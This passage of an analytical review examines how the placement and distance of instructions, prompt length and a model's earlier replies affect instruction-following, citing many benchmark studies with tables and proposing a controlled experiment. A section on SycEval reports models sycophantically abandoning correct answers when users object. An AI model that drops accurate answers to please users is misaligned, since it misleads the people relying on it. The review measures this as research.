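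Moving an instruction can't do much harm if the instruction is nearly redundant. Karmakar and Chatterjee's results provide some evidence of this. One of their prompts for the science test had no instruction, only the question followed by "The answer is:". Still, for four of the five models, the best and worst of the four prompts that didn't ask for reasoning scored within 11 points of each other. On AG News, the gap between best and worst was 24 to 54 points.

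Mao and colleagues' results fit too, since the model could tell from the question at the end that it should answer, but only the instruction showed that it should give a curious fact. The larger gains that Liu and colleagues found for unfamiliar language pairs also fit. Karmakar and Chatterjee similarly suggest that their own results arose because a single sentence separated from its instruction could look like text to continue, but they didn't test this.

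There are several results that the pattern doesn't explain well:

- Karmakar and Chatterjee also tested MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Nothing in a pair of sentences reveals that task, so moving the instruction should have done a lot of damage. Only two of the five models clearly got worse.
- Phi-4-mini lost 34 points on AG News but only 6 on SST-2, and Qwen-2.5-7B lost 23 and 6.5. Both tasks ask for a label for a short text, and it isn't obvious why one would need its instruction so much more than the other.
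- In BAMBOO's dialogues, the missing name makes the task fairly clear, yet moving the instruction to the end halved the average score. Moving an instruction also changes which text comes just before the answer, and here that seems to have mattered more.

In BAMBOO's question-answering results, moving the instruction and the question together made a difference of 8 points. This may be another exception, because a question states its own task, but the results don't show what effect moving the instruction alone would have.

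A second explanation for the AIME result is that the models generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before the final answer, so a short problem adds little to the distance between the instruction and that answer. Zhu and colleagues suggest a third, that the models may perform better with the layout they saw in training.

The pattern is therefore a hypothesis drawn from experiments that differ in their models, wording and scoring. To test it directly, someone could take a set of texts, insert into half of them a line that reveals the task, and compare the results of placing the same instruction before and after each text.

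### When the instruction moves to another turn

Moving an instruction can also change what a benchmark measures. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, examined SycEval, which tests sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. SycEval records whether a model changes its answer to a question after an objection. The objection includes an instruction to reply briefly, which makes the reply easier to grade. Gupta and colleagues moved this kind of instruction from the objection to the original question, one exchange earlier.

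In a multiple-choice version, the instruction was to reply with only a letter. Moving it to the question made Qwen2.5-3B give in 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often, on the same 36 questions that both had first answered correctly. The difference between the two models is statistically significant (p = 0.0059), but each model's shift is less certain on its own. The increase for Qwen2.5-3B falls to 14.3 points if all 42 questions it first answered correctly are included. The decrease for Qwen3-4B could be due to chance, although it grew to 11.1 points when the model ran at full numerical precision. The wording of the instruction also differed slightly between the two positions.

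A second test, with free-form answers, avoided the wording problem by moving SycEval's own sentence without changing its wording. Llama-3.1-8B gave in 5.1 points less often when the sentence was in the question. Qwen3-4B's rate changed by only 0.7 points, and a statistical test confirmed that any effect was negligible.

The length of the replies suggests how placement could have this effect. In the multiple-choice test, Llama's median reply to the objection was one character when the instruction was in the objection and 284 characters when it was in the question. Llama followed the nearby instruction more strictly, but this can make answers worse because it left no room to consider whether the user was right. With the instruction in the objection, Llama gave in to the objection 80.1% of the time, compared with 59.5% when there was no such instruction. Moving the instruction to the question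 lowered the rate by 7 points, which isn't statistically significant.

Benchmark authors should therefore publish their prompts word for word, including the turn in which each instruction appears. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend also reporting at least one other order for single-sentence classification and publishing the exact rule that turns a reply into a score. Both orders need testing on several models with the same questions. If SycEval tested only one order, a reader couldn't tell whether one model is more sycophantic than another or just reacts differently to the position of a formatting request.

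Gupta and colleagues add that sycophancy tests should count changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right separately. In the free-form test, moving the instruction cut the rate at which Llama abandoned correct answers from 54.7% to 42.8% but hardly changed the rate at which it corrected wrong ones. The combined figure of 5.1 points hides most of that improvement.

### What developers recommend

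AI companies have given conflicting advice on placement. In 2025, Anthropic's documentation for Claude recommended putting long documents at the top of the prompt, above the instructions and the question. Anthropic reported that putting the question at the end could improve responses by up to 30% in its tests. Google's documentation for Gemini likewise recommended putting the question after a long context. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) recommended placing instructions both before and after a long context, and advised that instructions that appear only once work better before the context than after it.

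OpenAI's preference for putting instructions first conflicts with most of the results above, but those come from other models. BAMBOO's results also don't support a general rule of placing the instruction at both ends. Doing so worked about as well as placing it only at the end for question answering, but worse than placing it only at the start for naming speakers. Since the better order varies with the model and the task, developers should test both on the same inputs before choosing one.

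## Telling distance apart from length, position and the number of rules

Text placed between an instruction and its input makes the prompt longer, changes the instruction's position in it and may add competing rules or facts. Researchers have separated several of these factors from distance, but mostly by moving facts, so it is unclear how far their results apply to instructions.

### Added text and empty gaps

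Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether long inputs hurt performance even when models have no trouble finding the relevant information. They split short problems into evidence and a question, and put filler between the two. The four tasks were adding up three of 50 listed numbers, school maths, multiple-choice questions and writing code. Most experiments used two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

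The models could find the evidence. When filler stretched the multiple-choice problems to 30,000 tokens, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 word for word, about as many as in the short versions, but its accuracy still fell by 24.2%.

That filler was essays, which could have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced it with blank space. With 30,000 spaces, accuracy fell by at least 7 points on every task, and by 48 points for Llama on the sums. In one example, a model calculated that x2 equals 100, but three steps later wrote that it didn't have the value of x2.

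They then moved all the blank space in front of the evidence, which put the evidence right next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. A gap between evidence and question can't explain this drop, so the added text itself must do some harm.

In the last condition the filler went back between evidence and question, but a mask stopped the model from attending to it. The model could therefore draw on exactly the same text as in the short problem. The only difference was a gap in the position numbers. The table shows accuracy without a gap, and the change in points with one:

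| Task | Llama, no gap | Gap of 7,500 | Gap of 30,000 | Mistral, no gap | Gap of 7,500 | Gap of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 97.0 | −35.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −11.0 | −34.0 |
| School maths | 86.1 | −3.3 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −4.8 | −15.1 |
| Multiple choice | 62.8 | −15.9 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −7.5 | −11.8 |
| Code | 57.3 | −22.0 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −8.5 | −7.9 |

Du and colleagues attribute all these losses to length, but the masked prompts widen the gap without adding usable text, so this condition is evidence about distance. Dilution can't be the cause, because masked tokens take no attention away from the evidence. High position numbers are also an unlikely cause. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, shifted whole texts by up to a million positions and found that the predicted token almost never changed.

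However, a masked gap is an unusual input, since models normally receive text at every position. Llama lost 50 points on the coding task with the masked gap but only 19.4 with the same amount of visible blank space, which suggests that the unusual input caused part of the 50-point loss.

The study also moved evidence rather than instructions. The question and any format requirements stayed at the end, next to the answer. The coding task comes closest to moving an instruction, because its evidence includes a description of what the function should do. On that task, with the longest gap, Llama's score nearly collapsed, while Mistral's fell by 8 points.

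Commercial models mostly lost less performance, although Du and colleagues could only test them with visible filler. With 30,000 spaces between evidence and question, GPT-4o lost 7 points in school maths and at most about 3 on the other tasks, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 in school maths. Claude lost 68 points on multiple choice. Its published results for the sums and for code are identical, which looks like a misprint, so I would not rely much on those two sets of results.

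### A dip in the middle or a steady decline

In many tests, models do best with information at the beginning or end of a long input and worst with information in between, a pattern researchers call "lost in the middle". If only distance from the answer mattered, models would instead use information better the closer it was to the end of the prompt. Kutomanov notes that in one early study, GPT-3.5 did worse when the document it needed was in the middle of the input than with no documents, when it answered 56.1% of questions correctly.

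The start of a prompt is the worst place for an instruction if performance declines steadily with distance, but one of the best if models perform worst on material in the middle.

Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, found that both patterns occur, depending on how full the context window is. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The relevant text, a short puzzle, came first, in the middle or last, and irrelevant text filled between 6% and 100% of the window. They measured the dip as

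(accuracy first − accuracy middle) + (accuracy last − accuracy middle)

and counted it as zero unless both differences were positive.

The dip was strongest when the input filled up to about half of the window. Beyond that, accuracy for text at the beginning fell to or below the level of the middle, while accuracy for text at the end held steady, so accuracy declined with distance from the end. Nobody has shown that the same threshold applies to a window of a million tokens. If it does, nearly all prompts are short enough for the beginning to be a good place for instructions. The puzzles also required models to look up facts and reason about them, not to obey rules.

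Veseli and colleagues also asked a simple lookup question about each puzzle. When a model answered it correctly, the position of the text made much less difference to its reasoning. Position therefore seems to affect mainly whether a model finds a fact, whereas Du and colleagues' results show that length and gaps also affect how it uses a fact it can find.

Newer models don't always show either pattern. *Context Rot* (2025), a report from the database company Chroma, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, on finding one sentence in a long text. Scores fell as the text got longer, but they didn't differ notably across 11 positions of the sentence. Moving the sentence within a text of fixed length changes its distance from the end, so the drop in scores on this task was due to the length of the text rather than the distance.

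### Facts that have to be combined

A model has to combine an instruction with an input, so tests that require two related facts are a closer analogy than tests that require only one. In *Lost in the Distance*, Wang, Kojima and colleagues (2025) gave models a text in which, for example, one sentence names the second person as Uriah Hawthorne and a later one describes the second person as a skilled puppeteer. The model had to connect the name to the description across up to 3,000 tokens of unrelated text.

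When GPT-4 had to give the description for a name, its score fell steadily from 98.8 with no gap to 79.2, 65.6 and 56.3 as the gap grew by 1,000 tokens at a time. The Gemini scores were less regular than the downward trend that Wang and colleagues describe for all the models. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 94.9 to 74.3 with the first 1,000 tokens and then barely changed, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 97.7 to 61.9 and then recovered to 76.0. For these two models, separating the two facts at all affected the score more than the size of the gap did.

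Adding text between the facts also makes the prompt longer. To check for this, Wang and colleagues put the same amount of text before or after the pair instead. Scores fell much less, so length alone can't explain the result.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, kept the prompt length fixed at 32,000 tokens. Each prompt in their benchmark, LongPiBench, has about ten relevant pieces of information, such as rows in a table. In one set of prompts, the pieces stay together and move from the beginning of the text to the end. In another, they start side by side and spread out in 15 steps until they span the whole text.

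On the table and document-search tasks, the larger models handled changes in position well, but not changes in spacing. In the Qwen 2.5 family, going from 7 to 14 billion parameters largely removed the drop in performance for information in the middle of the prompt, but even the 72-billion-parameter model remained sensitive to spacing. On the two search tasks, performance fell sharply as spacing first increased, then more slowly. By the benchmark's formula, each step adds only about 240 tokens to the gap between neighbouring pieces, which means that much of the loss again occurred at short gaps.

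Tian and colleagues also moved the query, which is an instruction because it tells the model what to pick out of the table. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-14B did much worse with the query at the end than at the beginning, even though the end is right next to the answer. The order of query and table probably mattered more than the query's distance from the answer.

### More rules and longer answers

Text between an instruction and its input often contains other instructions. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) measured how the number of instructions affects how well models follow them, while adding very little distance. They attached two to ten short rules about form, such as a minimum number of words, to each of 538 requests. Llama-3.3-70B followed 88% of the rules in lists of two and 66% in lists of ten. Mixtral-8x7B followed 56% and 39%, respectively.

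Since the order of the rules was random, Elder and colleagues could also compare positions in the list. They found no consistent relationship between a rule's position and how often models followed it, and models generally followed rules in the middle at least as often as the first or last. But ten one-sentence rules span perhaps 200 tokens, so we can't infer from this what happens over thousands.

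Elder and colleagues suggest that part of the decline comes from rules that are hard to follow together, such as writing at least 300 words and never repeating a word. To measure this, they had the model follow the rules two at a time and counted how often it broke at least one. A list's conflict score is the sum of these counts for all its pairs, divided by the number of rules. The average score rose from 0.24 for two rules to 2.03 for ten.

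This is weak evidence of conflict. Each rule in a list of ten is paired with nine others instead of one, and 2.03 divided by nine is 0.23, so the average pair was no harder to follow. The score also counts failures that conflict didn't cause. If a model follows each rule 88% of the time, it breaks at least one of two unrelated rules in about 23% of its responses. The number of rules clearly matters, but the reason is still unknown.

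Kutomanov's test of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, removes conflicts by design. Each rule replaces one word with another ("lake -> stone"), and the model has to rewrite a meaningless stream of words. The rules come first, then the text, then the model's answer. Across 642,430 replacements, Kutomanov estimated the effect of each factor with the others held constant:

- Doubling the number of rules cut the odds of a correct replacement by about a third.
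- The first eight rules in the list did about equally well, but for rules 65 to 128 the odds were only about a third of those for the first rule. These late rules were the closest to the text, so distance predicts the opposite.
- At the start of the answer, text length made little difference up to roughly 270 words. After that, each doubling divided the odds by about 5.
- Further into the answer, each doubling of a word's position divided the odds by about 14.

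Kutomanov suggests that compliance may fall during the answer because the model gets further from the rules, and says that this needs a separate test. The fitted curves give some reason to doubt this explanation. With a 10,000-word text, moving from the 1,000th word of the answer to the 2,000th adds 1,000 words of distance and divides the odds of compliance by about 6. Lengthening the text from 2,500 words to 10,000 adds 7,500 words of distance but divides the odds at the 2,000th word of the answer by less than 2. If distance were the main cause, the larger increase should lower the odds more.

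Kutomanov also tried distance from the start of the prompt as a factor. It added some information but couldn't replace text length or position in the answer. Another possible cause is that the model loses its place. In a third of requests, it skipped lines, merged them or stopped early, and the scoring counts every replacement after that point as wrong.

### Exact words and descriptions

Distance may matter only for some kinds of lookup. Oskin hid seven-digit codes in long texts, each with an identifying word, and asked for one of them in two ways. One question used the identifying word, while the other described the thing without sharing any content word with the passage, such as by asking about "the pet" when the passage was about "the cat". Each text also contained three similar codes as decoys.

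| Question and distance | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, 1,000 tokens back | 95% | 89% | 99% |
| Description, 5,000 tokens back | 63% | 44% | 84% |
| Description, 20,000 tokens back | not reported | 17% | 75% |
| Description, at long range | 7% | 9% | 0% |
| Exact word, at long range | 89% | 94% | 94% |

Long range means 32,000 tokens for Mistral and 128,000 for the Llama models. Models succeeded with the exact word at distances where they almost always failed with the description. When Oskin had the two smaller models start by naming the thing described, their success rate at long range rose from about one in seven to about seven in ten.

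Many rules resemble descriptions. A bare "9" shares no words with the teacher's rule about numbers without units, so a model has to connect the two by meaning. Kutomanov's "lake -> stone" contains the word it applies to. If rules behave like Oskin's codes, a long distance should weaken a rule that names a word in the input much less than one that describes a kind of input.

Oskin's results may not apply to rules. The models had to find a code after reading a question, whereas a rule at the start can influence how a model processes everything that follows. The three models are also old, and the largest still scored 75% at 20,000 tokens. Chroma found a milder version of the same effect in newer models, whose scores fell faster with length when the question and the hidden sentence were less similar in meaning, but its tests didn't use rules either.

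### An experiment that would isolate the distance

LongIns changed the number of copies of an instruction, and MGAL moved the candidate answers along with it. A cleaner test would use one rule and one input per prompt. It can't hold everything else constant, because three distances are tied together:

instruction-to-answer = instruction-to-input + length of input + input-to-answer

If the first distance changes, at least one of the others has to change too. The solution is to move the input and the rule separately. Suppose the rule takes 40 tokens, the input 60 and neutral filler 16,000, so that every prompt has 16,100 tokens:

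| Layout | Rule to input | Input to answer | Rule to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, input, filler | 0 | 16,000 | 16,060 |
| Rule, half the filler, input, other half | 8,000 | 8,000 | 16,060 |
| Rule, filler, input | 16,000 | 0 | 16,060 |
| Filler, rule, input | 0 | 0 | 60 |

In the top three layouts, the rule stays at the start, at a fixed distance from the answer, and only the input moves. Moving the input also brings it closer to the answer, so each layout needs a control in which the input contains its own instruction and an unrelated sentence replaces the rule. The control shows how much the input's position matters by itself.

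If compliance falls more from the top layout to the third than it does in the control, the cause is the distance between the instruction and the input. If the top three layouts score the same relative to their controls but the bottom one does better, the cause is the rule's distance from the answer or its position in the prompt.

The input must not reveal the task. A suitable rule would label a customer's message K if it asks for money back and M otherwise, with equal numbers of each. A second version could use the same messages but apply K to those that contain the word "refund", to compare a rule based on meaning with one based on exact words. Models should answer immediately in one run and reason first in another, since reasoning changes the distances. A copy of each prompt should ask the model to state the rule, to separate failures to recall the rule from failures to apply it. With open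 models, researchers could also mask the filler, as Du and colleagues did, to separate the effect of distance from the effect of the added text.

An 80% chance of detecting a fall in compliance from 80% to 75% would require about 1,100 prompts per layout, and up to twice as many after subtracting the control's result. With 2,200 prompts of 16,100 tokens for each of the four layouts and each of their controls, testing one version of the rule would take about 280 million tokens per model.

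## A task described once at the top of a conversation or again before the question

Gavin and colleagues suggested that models also lose track of instructions given early in a conversation, but LongIns contains no conversations. Two later studies tested this by comparing giving an instruction once at the start with repeating it later. Repetition usually helped in both, and in one it raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on science questions from 12.8% to 43.8%. Distance can explain only part of this benefit, because it stopped growing after about 16,000 tokens in one study and didn't grow at all in the other, where the replies already in the conversation mattered much more than how often the user stated the rule.

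### Science questions at the end of a long quiz

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025) built artificial conversations that ended with a question from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Questions and answers from MMLU, a broader multiple-choice test, preceded it and brought the total to between 4,000 and 64,000 tokens. These earlier exchanges were about science, medicine and maths in one version, and about subjects such as history, law and philosophy in the other.

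The task description, which includes the required answer format, appeared either in the first message only or both there and right before the final question. It came before the question in both layouts, so their order doesn't complicate the comparison the way it did in most of the placement experiments. The earlier answers in the conversation were prewritten and the same for every model. Each condition had three runs, each with different earlier exchanges and a new order of answer choices.

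The six models all date from 2024. This table gives the percentage of GPQA questions they answered correctly with no earlier text and with 64,000 tokens of it:

| Model | No earlier text | Science quiz, described once | Science quiz, repeated | Other subjects, described once | Other subjects, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.5 | 34.7 | 35.9 | 31.5 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 41.2 | 38.0 | 37.5 | 19.0 | 36.2 |
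| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.6 | 34.0 | 47.5 | 12.8 | 43.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5 | 47.3 | 55.2 | 46.0 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 44.1 | 48.3 | 35.5 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.1 | 29.3 | 40.4 | 20.5 | 41.6 |

After a quiz on other subjects, repeating the task description recovered about 85% of the average loss. Claude 3 Haiku barely changed in any condition. The standard deviation between runs was as high as 5 points, so small differences, such as Sonnet's after the science quiz, could be due to chance.

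The same test that worked for LongIns applies here. If repetition helps because it removes distance, it should help more in longer conversations. Averaging the published scores over the six models gives these gains, in percentage points:

| Total length in tokens | Gain from repeating, science quiz | Gain from repeating, other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| 16,000 | 6.6 | 15.5 |
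| 32,000 | 6.1 | 16.0 |
| 64,000 | 6.2 | 15.9 |

After the science quiz, the gain was almost the same at 64,000 tokens as at 4,000. After the other subjects, it nearly doubled between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, then stayed flat up to 64,000. An effect of distance could cause this rise and then level off. But at the same distance, the gain was about two and a half times as large after the other subjects as after science, so the content of the text in between must matter too.

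### Right answers in the wrong form

Guessing on every question would give a score of about 25%. Three of the six models scored below that after 64,000 tokens of other subjects, which suggests that the problem wasn't a loss of knowledge. Hankache and colleagues read the replies and found that formatting was the main cause. The models often picked the right option but gave it in a form that the scoring program couldn't read, such as LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. Other errors included wrong choices and replies that got stuck repeating the same tokens.

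The study doesn't count these errors, but the scores allow a rough estimate. If Gemini 1.5 Flash's readable replies were no better than guesses, it must have given an unreadable or irrelevant reply to about half of the questions to score 12.8%. If its readable replies were as accurate as its replies without any earlier text, the share rises to 73%. The same model scored 43.8% when the description appeared again before the question, so it could still solve most of the problems it had solved without the earlier text.

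The scores are therefore low mostly because the model didn't follow the format instruction. A misformatted answer is as bad as a wrong one for a developer whose software reads the answers, though a person reading them might hardly notice.

Surprisingly, the format broke down even though every earlier answer in the conversation used it correctly. Some of the conversations had more than 1,000 messages, so they contained hundreds of examples. These weren't enough, but we can't tell whether they helped, since no condition left them out or used a different format. They may have helped more when they resembled the final question, which would explain why the science quiz did less damage. Or a physics problem after a long quiz about law may look like a new request, to which the old format no longer applies. Hankache and colleagues suggest that models favour continuity, which is compatible with either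 explanation.

### Copies, length and conversation

Repeating the description before the question adds a second copy and also puts one closer to the question. An extra run in the full results, which the main text doesn't discuss, helps separate these two effects. In that run, Gemini 1.5 Flash apparently received the description only in the last message, after 16,000 tokens on other subjects. It scored 44.1%, compared with 44.3% with the description in both places and 18.0% with it only at the top. The copy near the question therefore accounted for almost all of the improvement, at least for this model at this length.

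The total length seems to matter little once the description is next to the question. Hankache and colleagues also put the description and the question after up to 64,000 tokens of shuffled passages from *Moby-Dick* and *Frankenstein*. This lowered accuracy by less than a point on average for Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini lost about 10% of its score, though its results varied a lot between runs. Du and colleagues found a much larger effect of length, but their filler separated the evidence from the question, while Hankache and colleagues put the whole question after the filler.

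Real conversations lowered scores more than novels did. With 64,000 tokens of chats between people and older chatbots, the same five models lost an average of 4.5 points, even though the description was again right before the question. Unlike the novels, these chats contained earlier requests and replies, which the model might treat as a guide to what to do next.

The study didn't test a task description at the top followed by novels. If the models lost the answer format there too, distance or dilution would be a likely cause, but if they kept it, the earlier quiz answers would be the better explanation. Hankache and colleagues attribute the losses to dilution, but they didn't measure attention, and their two layouts can't separate dilution from the influence of earlier turns.

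### Simple rules in shorter conversations

Robinette, Hard and colleagues (*We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, 2026) varied the earlier replies directly. Their benchmark, VerIFY, has 28 rules simple enough to check with a yes or no. Thirteen are about style, such as starting each response with "Indeed" or using bullet points. The other 15, which they class as security or alignment, mostly ban a word or a letter.

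The user states the rule in the first message, and a prewritten conversation follows. Only the model's reply to the last message is scored. Conversations have 10, 25 or 50 turns, where a turn is a user message and its reply. Half of the final messages invite a reply that breaks the rule. For example, if the rule bans the word "green", the last question might be about the colour of grass.

The researchers also varied how often they stated the rule: never, once at the start, or in every user message, including the last. They varied the earlier replies too, leaving them unaltered, editing all of them to obey the rule, or editing all of them to break it. The four open models (Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B) are all from 2024.

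Compliance fell in conversations that were short by current standards. When the rule was stated once and the earlier replies were unaltered, the four models followed it 54.5% of the time on average at 10 turns (about 900 tokens) and 44.5% at 50 turns (about 4,700 tokens).

Stating the rule in every message helped, but it didn't help more in longer conversations. Averaged over the models and the three kinds of earlier replies, it raised compliance by 7.7 points at 10 turns, 7.3 at 25 and 7.0 at 50. Going from 10 to 50 turns lowered compliance by 12.1 points when the rule appeared only at the start and by 12.9 points when it appeared in every message. If distance from the rule had caused the decline, a copy in the last message should have prevented most of it.

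The pattern was the same when every earlier reply obeyed the rule. Compliance then fell by 7.4 points with the rule stated once and by 6.8 points with the rule in every message. This addresses the objection that when the user states a rule 50 times and the replies keep ignoring it, the conversation suggests that the rule doesn't matter, which could cancel the benefit of a nearby copy.

The fall in compliance may have more to do with the amount of text than with the number of turns. VerIFY also has conversations made from everyday dialogue, which uses fewer tokens per turn than the question-and-answer text behind the other figures in this section. When the rule was stated once and the replies were unaltered, compliance was 53.3% after 50 turns of dialogue (about 2,800 tokens) and 49.6% after 25 turns of questions and answers (about 2,300 tokens). The two kinds of text also differ in content,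 so this is only weak evidence.

### Earlier replies as examples

The earlier replies had a much larger effect than repetition. This table shows average compliance at 50 turns for the four models, calculated from the published results and split by type of rule:

| Earlier replies | Type of rule | Rule never stated | Stated once | Stated in every message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Style | 4.2 | 20.0 | 29.2 |
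| All break the rule | Style | 1.9 | 16.7 | 25.0 |
| All obey the rule | Style | 47.9 | 68.7 | 75.8 |
| Unaltered | Security and alignment | 61.7 | 65.7 | 73.7 |
| All break the rule | Security and alignment | 27.5 | 24.7 | 28.5 |
| All obey the rule | Security and alignment | 61.0 | 66.2 | 71.9 |

With style rules, obedient replies raised compliance by nearly 50 points over unaltered ones, while disobedient replies made little difference. With the bans, disobedient replies had the large effect and obedient ones made little difference. This is because, as in Mittal's comparison, ordinary replies already break most of the style rules and obey most of the bans.

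The models were largely copying what the conversation showed them. They followed the style rule 47.9% of the time when nobody had stated it but every earlier reply followed it, more than twice as often as when the user had stated it once and the earlier replies were unaltered. Robinette and colleagues conclude that, for the two smaller models, stating the rule makes no difference if the earlier replies obey it. Their figures support this only weakly for Gemma 7B and contradict it for Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B's compliance at 50 turns, across all rules, rose from 57.9% with no rule stated to 65.4% with the rule stated once and 83.9% with the rule in every message.

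The scores for bans also show why a benchmark needs a condition without the instruction. The models scored 65.7% after 50 turns and 61.7% when they had never seen the bans, so stating a ban once raised the score by about 4 points. Without the second score, the first could be misread as showing that the models remembered most of the bans.

This creates a problem for any test of distance in real conversations. Each time a model breaks a rule, it adds a bad example to the context, so compliance would decline over the conversation even if distance to the instruction had no effect. Conversely, if a model follows the rule from the beginning, its earlier replies may help it keep following the rule.

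The two studies seem to disagree, because earlier correctly formatted answers didn't keep the model using the format in the quiz conversations, while earlier replies that followed the rules helped a lot in VerIFY. VerIFY's rules are easier to copy, since a reply on any subject can start with "Indeed". A GPQA question takes much more work than the earlier quiz questions, and a model working through it may return to the style it normally uses for hard problems, though neither study tested this.

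### Getting a model back on track

Robinette and colleagues also tested six ways to restore compliance after a violation. They took conversations in which every reply obeyed the rule and inserted one bad reply five turns before the end. The model then wrote the next four replies itself, and they applied the remedy after each violation. Five of the remedies change only the text:

- Reinstruct repeats the rule in the next user message, which takes about 30 tokens.
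- Teach adds an explanation of what was wrong with the reply, for about 50 tokens in total.
- Rewrite replaces the bad reply in the history with a corrected one, written by a language model.
- Combine gives the explanation, the corrected reply and the rule in the next message, for about 80 tokens.
- Summarize replaces the whole conversation with a summary, followed by the rule and the next question.

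The sixth, instruction-guided attention, changes the model's calculations. It computes attention separately over the instruction and over everything else, then mixes the two results:

output = 0.6 × (result from the instruction) + 0.4 × (result from the rest)

The instruction therefore keeps a fixed share of 60% however long the conversation gets, so it can't be diluted. The researchers chose 60% because 80% made Gemma 7B write gibberish.

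The table shows the percentage of final replies that obeyed the rule, averaged over the three conversation lengths:

| Remedy | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 46.4 | 61.7 | 80.0 |
| Reinstruct | 63.3 | 77.6 | 65.4 | 84.3 |
| Teach | 63.1 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 86.3 |
| Rewrite | 63.6 | 52.4 | 61.2 | 80.4 |
| Combine | 53.7 | 73.5 | 61.8 | 84.8 |
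| Summarize | 61.0 | 79.4 | 60.0 | 78.8 |
| Instruction-guided attention | 41.0 | 83.1 | not tested | not tested |

Repeating the rule helped all four models, and adding an explanation made little further difference. Combine probably hurt Gemma 7B because it kept showing the model the forbidden words. Instruction-guided attention made Gemma 7B worse, mainly because the model often declined to answer.

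The paper's headline result is a relative improvement of up to 79%, from 46.4% to 83.1% for Gemma 2 27B, but it depends on a strange baseline. Without a remedy, that model followed style rules only 1.5% of the time at 50 turns, after 44 replies that followed the rules and one bad one. In the earlier experiment, it had followed them 34.6% of the time after 49 bad replies. It is hard to see why one bad reply should do more damage than 49. The model wrote the last four replies itself in this test, and long replies would have pushed the rule further back, but that seems too small a change to explain the drop. For the other three models, repeating the rule raised compliance by 4 to 7 points, which is probably a better guide to the effect.

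The results for Gemma 2 27B are also some evidence that bad examples don't explain all of the failures to comply. Correcting the bad replies in the model's history raised compliance by only 6 points, while repeating the rule raised it by 31.

### Newer models

Both studies used models that their makers have since replaced, and neither tested system prompts. Nobody seems to have repeated either comparison on models released in 2026, so the evidence about current models is indirect.

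The closest test is *SEQUOR*, which covers ten open models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. When the user gave one rule in the first turn, average accuracy fell by 26% over 50 turns, more than twice the loss of the best model. In another version, the user replaced the rule with a new one every ten turns. Each time, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even after 40 turns. A long conversation therefore doesn't stop a model from following a rule it has just received, which agrees with the quiz results.

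After each replacement, however, accuracy fell faster than it had after the first turn, although the new rule was no further away. A new rule also has an advantage besides being close, because the conversation contains no earlier failed attempts to follow it. And when a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the benchmark dropped the oldest text, so the original rule may have been missing from some of the long conversations.

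Kruthof tried something like a reminder on newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one condition, the conversation paused after the second and fourth exchanges so that the model could go back over the research brief. The pauses made some models, but not all, less likely to break constraints that they could still state. The effect was weaker than in the two studies of older models, perhaps because the pressure to add new ideas continued after each pause. A reminder can't help much if the model can already state the rule but gives priority to the latest request.

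More recent evidence suggests that a model's earlier replies influence its later ones. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that models imitate their own previous responses as if these were examples to follow, and do so more when the context is longer. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traced most failures in multi-turn conversations to the model's previous responses. It also found that models stuck to those responses about equally strongly whether they were good or bad.

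*IHDec* (2026) changed the replies in conversations where users make demands that conflict with the system prompt. One version replaced every earlier reply with a short acknowledgement. In another, GPT-4o wrote new replies to the same requests with the conflicting demands removed. Both versions reduced the decline in compliance over the conversation. The acknowledgements shortened the conversation, which brings the system prompt closer, but the new replies should have been nearer to normal length.

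Another way to remove bad examples is to delete old turns. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that Gemma 3 12B could carry out a series of simple steps for longer when it saw only the most recent ones, because it saw fewer of its own errors. This works only for tasks that don't depend on earlier turns. It would also delete an instruction given once at the start, so the developer has to keep that instruction or repeat it.

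It isn't clear whether reasoning stops a model's earlier errors from causing more. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites tests on Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters in which earlier errors led to further errors at every size unless the models reasoned before answering. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that reasoning models were also vulnerable to their previous mistakes, though far more accurate overall. In that study, the mistakes occurred within one long answer instead of across turns, which might account for the difference.

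*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested whether AI agents comply with regulations over two turns. After the agent's first answer, the user asked it to double-check, without pointing out any error. Agents that had complied generally still did so 80% to 100% of the time, and those that hadn't often corrected themselves. The exception was GLM, whose compliant answers tended to get worse while its violations persisted.

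## How the hold of a system prompt changes over many turns

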